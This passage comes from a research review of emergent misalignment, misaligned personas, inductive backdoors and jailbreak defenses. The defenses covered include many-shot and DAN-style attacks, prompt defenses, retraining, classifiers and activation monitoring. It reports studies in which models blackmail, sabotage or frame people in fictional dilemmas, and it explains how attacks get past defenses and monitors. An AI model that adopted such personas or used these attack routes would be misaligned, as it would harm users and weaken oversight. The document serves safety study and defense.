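Reinforcement learning provides a further hint. The OpenAI researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is just one number per answer, which is too little information to specify a new character in detail. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned other personas, including DAN.

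The misaligned character was also easy to remove. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so part of the narrow coding habit remained after the misaligned character was gone. Models' descriptions of themselves may recover less fully. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), self-assessed misalignment rose from 0.043 to 0.525 after harmful fine-tuning and fell only to 0.187 after retraining.

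Nadaf looked for a villain persona in a model before any bad fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and used the difference in activations to find a small set of directions for each of four subjects. Removing the directions shared across subjects throughout a bad fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made it misaligned without any training. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona.

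### Whether safety training created the villain

Nadaf found these directions in a model that had already been through post-training, so they could come from the villains in pre-training text, or safety training could have sharpened them by teaching the model what to avoid. If safety training makes the villain easier to bring out, the same bad fine-tuning should do more damage to a safety-trained model than to one without that training.

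OpenAI's researchers ran this comparison with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which had gone through post-training without the safety data. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini was substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Neither result suggests that safety training made the villainous persona easier to bring out. But the helpful-only models had still been trained to be assistants, so the comparison tests only the effect of including refusals and other safety data in that training.

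In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same bad examples. In some runs they adjusted all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Bad fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, base | Misaligned answers, instruct |
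|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.84% | 3.41% |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice, all weights | 21.25% | 22.12% |

The instruct model is slightly worse in every row, as the conjecture predicts, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for it. In the first row, the increase over a control trained on secure code was 1.41 percentage points for the base model and 3.31 for the instruct model, with overlapping confidence intervals. The measure also counts incoherent answers as not misaligned, which could make the base model look better if it gives more of them.

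The base model's activations already distinguished misaligned from aligned responses well, with a score of about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The villain persona therefore probably predates post-training. Drake and Eberstadt caution that modern pre-training data may include text written by aligned models, so even a base model may have been influenced by them.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation that doesn't require a misaligned persona, in which bad fine-tuning erodes safety training and the base model's behavior returns. In its tests, the base and misaligned models gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful text, while the instruct model gave it a low probability. Drake and Eberstadt found that erosion can't fully explain the misalignment. All their fine-tuned instruct models moved back toward the base model by about the same amount,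 including those trained on secure code, which stayed well behaved. Only the models trained on insecure code with LoRA also moved toward the misaligned persona.

The erosion account is that the bad behavior was suppressed and then came back, while the persona account is that fine-tuning amplified a character from earlier training. Neither account requires safety training to have created an opposite character.

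### One villain or several

If post-training had created a mirror image of the Assistant, fine-tuning on bad examples should bring out roughly the same character whatever the examples are about. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data. They asked each model 350 questions and had another model grade the answers for harm. They also asked each model, 150 times, which of two descriptions it resembled, one of an aligned AI and the other of a misaligned AI.

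Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, while models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice never chose it. The second group also gave harmful answers. When only the worst of ten attempts at each question was counted, the harmful share was 87% to 93% for the first group, compared with 65% for the code model, 92% for the legal model and 97% for the security model.

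The researchers call the first pattern a *coherent persona* and the second an *inverted persona*. The difference also appeared when a model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The financial-advice model identified 99% of its most harmful answers as its own, while the insecure-code model identified only 14% of its most harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

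An inverted persona is a little like Nardo's deceptive waluigi, who claims to be good, but the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, so it isn't hiding them. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without changing its self-description much. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, which supports their suggestion.

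The misaligned character can also be cruder than a well-played villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires in various roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent when asked the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer dimensions. This suggests that fine-tuning both selected a bad character and damaged the model's ability to tell characters apart.

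Other evidence points to a family of bad characters. Several of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o represent sarcasm or satire, and different features produced different kinds of misbehavior. Moving away from the default Assistant doesn't lead straight to malice, since Lu and colleagues found bards, ghosts and mystical prose at the far end of the Assistant Axis. The directions Nadaf extracted for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random ones would, so the bad characters do have something in common, but a shared core of recklessness or ill will is much less than an exact opposite of the Assistant.

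The closest result to an exact reversal comes from reward models, which score answers during post-training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, with the harmful answer marked as better, reversed its preferences in seven other subjects. The same data produced a less complete reversal in the language model from which the reward model was built. A reward model outputs a single score, so good and bad are two ends of one scale. The result fits Nardo's argument that a trait's sign is simple to change. However, the reversal required new training, and a chat model's character has no single scale to reverse.

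### Training a good character and getting a bad one

An experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* comes much closer to the conjecture than emergent misalignment does, because it starts from good examples instead of bad ones. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator, even though the date 1984 didn't appear in the training data.

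An ordinary GPT-4.1 would presumably not turn malevolent if told the year. If so, training toward a good character made it possible for a much shorter prompt to bring out the opposite character, as the weak reading predicts. But this case is unusually favorable to the effect, because the films had already given the model a good and an evil version of the same machine, and a date that separates them. Few characters that developers train have such a well-known double, though a chatbot might be a partial exception, since many stories feature a helpful computer that turns on people.

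Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering a model's activations away from a misaligned persona can backfire when the model is being fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time when trained with steering and about 24% when trained without it, and the result held in three training runs. Fitting the bad data despite the steering may have required larger weight changes toward the persona, which remained when the steering stopped. Normal safety training doesn't reward bad answers while pushing against them, so this is probably more a problem for attempts to counteract bad training data than evidence that good training produces misaligned personas.

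*Thoughts on the waluigi effect* distinguishes how well a model plays the opposite character from how easily a prompt brings that character out. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading chat models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored the portrayals, deducting points for each inconsistency with the character's traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models did worst on traits such as deceitfulness and often replaced scheming with plain aggression.

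Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' weaker portrayals of villains. If they are right, safety training makes a model worse at playing the opposite of a good assistant. But they didn't test base models, and villains may simply be harder to write. A scheming character has to seem pleasant to other characters while being malicious, and an automated judge could mistake the pleasantness for inconsistency.

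### Text about AI in pre-training

If models take their characters from pre-training text, the way that text portrays AI should affect how they behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary data and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The test gave each base model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

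| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model lost a slight preference. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. Many of the positive documents describe an AI that considers the bad action before rejecting it. If naming a violation made it more likely, as Nardo's argument from rules suggests, these documents should have made the model choose the bad action more often.

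All four models then went through identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a behavior more easily if the model has seen many examples of it. Training on good examples didn't protect against emergent misalignment, however, so a model with a good default character can still have a bad one that fine-tuning brings out.

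Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the good character into the training text by inserting first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, the character judged the preceding text by a written set of principles. Half the annotated text was harmful. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments included from the start, only near the end, at both stages or not at all. All the models then had the same post-training, which taught them to answer users in the commenting character's voice.

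This is the closest available substitute for a test at equal prompt effort, because the models received different amounts of training toward a good character but face the same attacks. On eight sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, including DAN-style role-play, every model trained with the comments was more resistant than the models trained without them. Adding the comments near the end of pre-training was enough to produce this resistance. Choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas improved only when the comments were included from the start. The advantage over adding them late was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

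More training toward a good character therefore made these small models more resistant to the attacks. But the attacks tested only whether the models would comply with harmful requests, not whether they could be made to adopt a fully opposite character.

### How the results bear on each reading

On the weak reading of the Waluigi effect, training a model to play a good character lets a shorter prompt bring out the opposite character. On the strong reading, this training makes the opposite character more likely to appear without being asked for.

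| Evidence | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature | Untouched: shows that a villain exists, not that good training made it easier to prompt | Untouched: the villain appeared after bad training |
| Bad fine-tuning with and without safety training | Slightly weakened, though the test used training instead of prompts | Untouched: all the models had bad training |
| Several inconsistent bad characters (Weckauff and colleagues) | Weakened, if it requires one exact opposite | Weakened in the same way |
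| Good Terminator turning bad in 1984 (Betley and colleagues) | Supported, for a character with a famous double | Untouched: the switch needed a cue |
| Poorly played villains (Yi and colleagues) | Slightly weakened | Untouched |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs (Tice and colleagues) | Untouched: nobody prompted for the opposite | Weakened |
| Comments by a good character (Minder and colleagues) | Weakened for harmful compliance | Weakened by the better choices in dilemmas |

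The weak reading remains plausible for elaborate characters whose opposites are familiar from stories. For the simpler question of whether a model helps with harmful requests, existing evidence favors the ordinary expectation that training a model to behave well makes bad behavior harder to bring out.

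## Defenses, and whether resistance means removal

A model can keep a behavior even after a defense makes it harder to bring out. Developers can defend against jailbreaks by changing the prompt before the model reads it, changing the model's weights, or checking what the model writes. Only changing the weights could remove a behavior. The other two defenses, as well as activation capping, leave the weights unchanged and protect users only while they are switched on.

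### Adding text to the prompt

Anthropic's researchers tested two prompt defenses against attacks that used 205 harmful shots and deceptive requests. Putting examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while putting warnings about jailbreaks before and after the incoming prompt lowered it to 2%.

The small benefit of the refusals may be noise. In the main experiments, the undefended success rate for the same category and number of shots was 72.7%, so the difference between two undefended runs was larger than the effect of the refusals. The effect of the warnings is far too large to be noise, but the researchers left the question of whether such warnings make a model less useful to later work.

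Chen and colleagues made a single refusal much more effective by moving it after the user's request. Their 2026 method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange there, consisting of a harmful question and a refusal. Against many-shot attacks on HarmBench, it cut the success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%.

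On Llama, the same exchange lowered the rate only to 58.0% when placed before the shots and to 42.5% when placed in the middle. This fits Anthropic's results, where refusals at the start had little effect and warnings on both sides had a large one.

Chen and colleagues propose that a many-shot prompt acts like temporary harmful fine-tuning. On this view, SafeEnd works because the refusal it adds acts like a training step in the opposite direction. They suggest that one such step can cancel hundreds of harmful ones because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's activations, so a refusal pushes strongly in one direction while the harmful examples push in scattered directions.

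This explanation doesn't fit their results well. In their formula the pushes add up, so the position of the refusal shouldn't matter. In the formula, the refusal also changes the model's representation of the request, which can't happen in a model like Llama because later text doesn't affect the activations at earlier tokens. The refusal can affect only what comes after it, including the point where the answer begins. A simpler explanation is that recent text has the most influence at that point, much as attention heads tend to favor recent examples in ordinary tasks.

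There was little sign that ending the prompt with an unrelated refusal confused the model. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn attack to zero on all four models. Such a perfect result deserves some caution, particularly because all the attacks predated the defense and nobody had adapted them to it.

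If the company running Llama leaves out the added exchange, the success rate returns to 63.5%. SafeEnd therefore blocks the behavior without removing it.

### Retraining against many-shot attacks

Anthropic's attempts to train against many-shot attacks raised the intercept of the power law but left its exponent almost unchanged. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports a better result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with a good reply. Half of these attacks used the real role labels and half used invented ones. The training data also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's general abilities.

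The next table compares attacks with invented labels before and after fine-tuning. It describes the line that best fits the log of the average NLL per token. A negative slope means that more shots make the harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
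| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On insults, the fine-tuning changed the exponent but not the intercept, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Extra shots no longer helped the attacker in three of the four sets. They still helped in set 1, even though the training data included other questions from the same source.

Fine-tuning also improved the model's replies. With 48 shots and the real labels, the original model answered about 55% of the questions in set 1 appropriately, and 3% or 4% of those in the insult test. After fine-tuning, the figures were 98% and at least 97%. The model still learned a harmless task from examples equally well, so a developer may be able to flatten the slope for harmful examples without much damage to in-context learning. Its style got somewhat worse, since automated judges usually preferred the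 original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

The researchers credit their success to the invented labels, because the model fine-tuned without them didn't generalize beyond its training data. The length of the training attacks may also matter. They trained on attacks of up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and tested only up to 48, so no test was longer than the longest training attacks. Anthropic's longest tests had three times as many shots as its training examples. The flatter slope is good evidence that training can protect a model against attacks of the lengths it was trained on, but doesn't show how the model would respond to 200 shots.

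They also tried activation steering, which was either too weak to stop the attacks or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Another variant trained the model to predict the harmful replies inside the invented dialogues. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they rejected it because the model might have learned the bad behavior.

### Training in a safe role

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer by giving them a good character. They had another model, Qwen3-Max, write a profile of an honest, kind and competent person, then answer questions from personality and values surveys as that person. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations and responded to those in character. The training data combined these answers with 240 refusals of harmful requests but left out the profile, so the trained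 models had to learn the character from the answers.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal amount of text containing ordinary conversations and standard refusals to the same 240 requests. The table shows how often the models answered harmful questions placed inside popular jailbreak prompts, including DAN-style ones.

| Model | Original | Standard refusals | Safe role |
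|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 76.75% | 3.93% | 1.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 66.58% | 30.09% | 13.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 53.68% | 26.15% | 27.01% |
| LRC-4B, base | 70.34% | 59.74% | 48.38% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, instruct | 61.45% | 51.28% | 55.30% |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruct | 7.18% | 1.28% | 7.18% |

The safe role beat standard refusals on three of the four base models but did worse on both models that had already been post-trained. Pang and colleagues suggest that these two models already had a settled character, which made a new one harder to learn. If so, the method would be less useful for improving existing chatbots. The results are also further evidence against the Waluigi effect for harmful requests, because training in a good character made these jailbreaks less effective on five of the six models and no more effective on the sixth.

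A harder test forced each reply to begin with a friendly phrase of agreement. For the Llama model trained on standard refusals, this raised the average success rate of plain harmful requests from 3.1% to 42.6%, so much of its safety evidently depended on the first few words of the reply. With safe-role training, the rate rose only from 0.9% to 16.5%. That training made the model's safety less dependent on those opening words, but did not remove the harmful behavior. On the Qwen 2.5 instruct model, safe-role training slightly raised the attack's success rate, from 22.5% before any extra training to 28.6%.

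The character had less effect as a prompt than as training data. When the researchers put the profile in LRC-4B's system prompt, the average success rate across their standard tests fell from 37.2% to 33.0%. Training on the character's answers lowered it to 18.8%.

Some of this resistance is a greater tendency to refuse. After safe-role training, Llama fully answered only 54.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, though that was more than the 30.0% it answered after training on standard refusals.

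### How far alignment training carries over

Removing a behavior would require training whose effects hold in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

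However, training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas matched the 1% result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best in the audits.

Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had attached good behavior to the Claude character, and that without it the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. This would also explain why persona prompts work, although the test measured misbehavior in a story, not answers to harmful requests.

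One defense aims to improve the behavior a model falls back on by training it on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully taken on the Claude character.

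Similar documents can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result with the kind of documents that Tice and colleagues added to pre-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations resembling the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a gain on one test is weak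 evidence of a general change.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) similarly writes that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this almost seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so that study's methods evidently hadn't solved the problem.

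Training against a known, measurable failure may still come to require little time and computation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods beat those from 28 experienced human researchers, and they also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for. But these tests measure only how often a model misbehaves, and a low rate could mean that the behavior was suppressed rather than removed.

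### Signs that the behavior is still there

Further training on harmless data can reveal harmful abilities that a defense didn't remove. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six ways of fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks. After a small amount of training, models were about equally resistant to jailbreaks whichever method was used. With more training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization weakened resistance the most. Mathematics problems don't teach a model to answer harmful questions, so if the DAN prompt works better after a model trains on them, the ability to give harmful answers must have survived the original safety training.

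Some training methods preserved resistance to jailbreaks better. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics with inoculation prompting, a model solved 73.5% of the test problems, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. With odds ratio preference optimization, which combines supervised training with a comparison between good and bad answers, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time, but the model solved only 60.0% of the problems. The training method therefore partly determines how much a company weakens the developer's defenses when it adapts a chat model.

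Methods meant to erase knowledge have a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after researchers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The more general methods seemed to work like a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior when it receives a certain kind of input. The model would then score badly on the forbidden subject even though it still contained the facts.

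Neither the many-shot fine-tuning nor the safe-role training has passed the retraining tests that would support claiming the behavior was removed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* acknowledges that further training can undo any safety fine-tuning on a model whose weights are public.

### Classifiers outside the model

A company can also leave the chat model as it is and add a *classifier*, a separate system that labels text as acceptable or harmful. The classifier can check the user's message before it reaches the chat model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. If it labels either one harmful, the service withholds the answer or stops it partway through.

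LlamaGuard-3, the main judge in Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd experiments, is a classifier of this kind. If a company used it to screen Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it would block every answer that it had counted as a successful attack. The success rate measured by LlamaGuard-3 would fall from 63.5% to zero, although Llama itself would be unchanged and would still write just as many harmful answers. The product would be safer, but some harmful answers would still reach users because no classifier recognizes every one.

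An output classifier has an advantage against persona prompts and many-shot attacks because it can assess the chat model's answer without reading the prompt that elicited it. But without the prompt, it can miss harm that depends on context, such as advice about shell companies given to a user who wants to evade tax.

False alarms also limit classifiers. As an invented example, suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A developer can reduce false alarms by using the strictest classifiers only for the most dangerous subjects.

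A monitor can read the chat model's activations as well as its text. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Lindsey argues that monitoring activations is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This matters most for detecting a model's hidden intentions. Dangerous instructions must appear in the output to be useful, so an output classifier may still catch them.

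### Where the models of 2026 stand

A test of a commercial chatbot usually measures the model and its filters together. Suppose that testers try 1,000 jailbreaks on each of two invented products:

| Product | Harmful answers the model writes | Answers the filter blocks | Answers that reach the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Attacks succeed against both products 0.5% of the time, but A's model gives harmful answers ten times as often before filtering. That difference would matter if the filter failed or someone ran the model without it.

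A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it got past both the model and any filters that were running. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues' strongest text attacks succeeded about half the time on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, so these models wrote harmful answers at least that often if the automated grading was correct. A refusal might have come from either the model or a filter, so the failed attempts don't show how much the model itself resisted.

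*Involuntary In-Context Learning* found that developers seem to have hardened frontier models against the simplest few-shot attacks. Anthropic has also changed its training since its Claude 4 models, whose assessment revealed increased susceptibility to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts. Kutasov and colleagues describe training with more varied system prompts, some of which invent a situation where helping with a harmful request is supposedly acceptable, much as many role-play jailbreaks do. In their experiments, this training gave a small but significant improvement on the fictional dilemmas, which is only indirect evidence about role-play jailbreaks.

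None of these results includes a success rate for persona prompts or for hundreds of shots on the newest systems, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. The high rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 came from short prompts with altered examples. Ding and colleagues' September tests of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 measured changes in manner during long coding sessions, not harmful answers. A developer could measure the model's resistance separately from the filters' by running the same attacks with the filters off and then on, and publishing both rates. Outside testers can rarely do this because they normally reach the model through the company's service.
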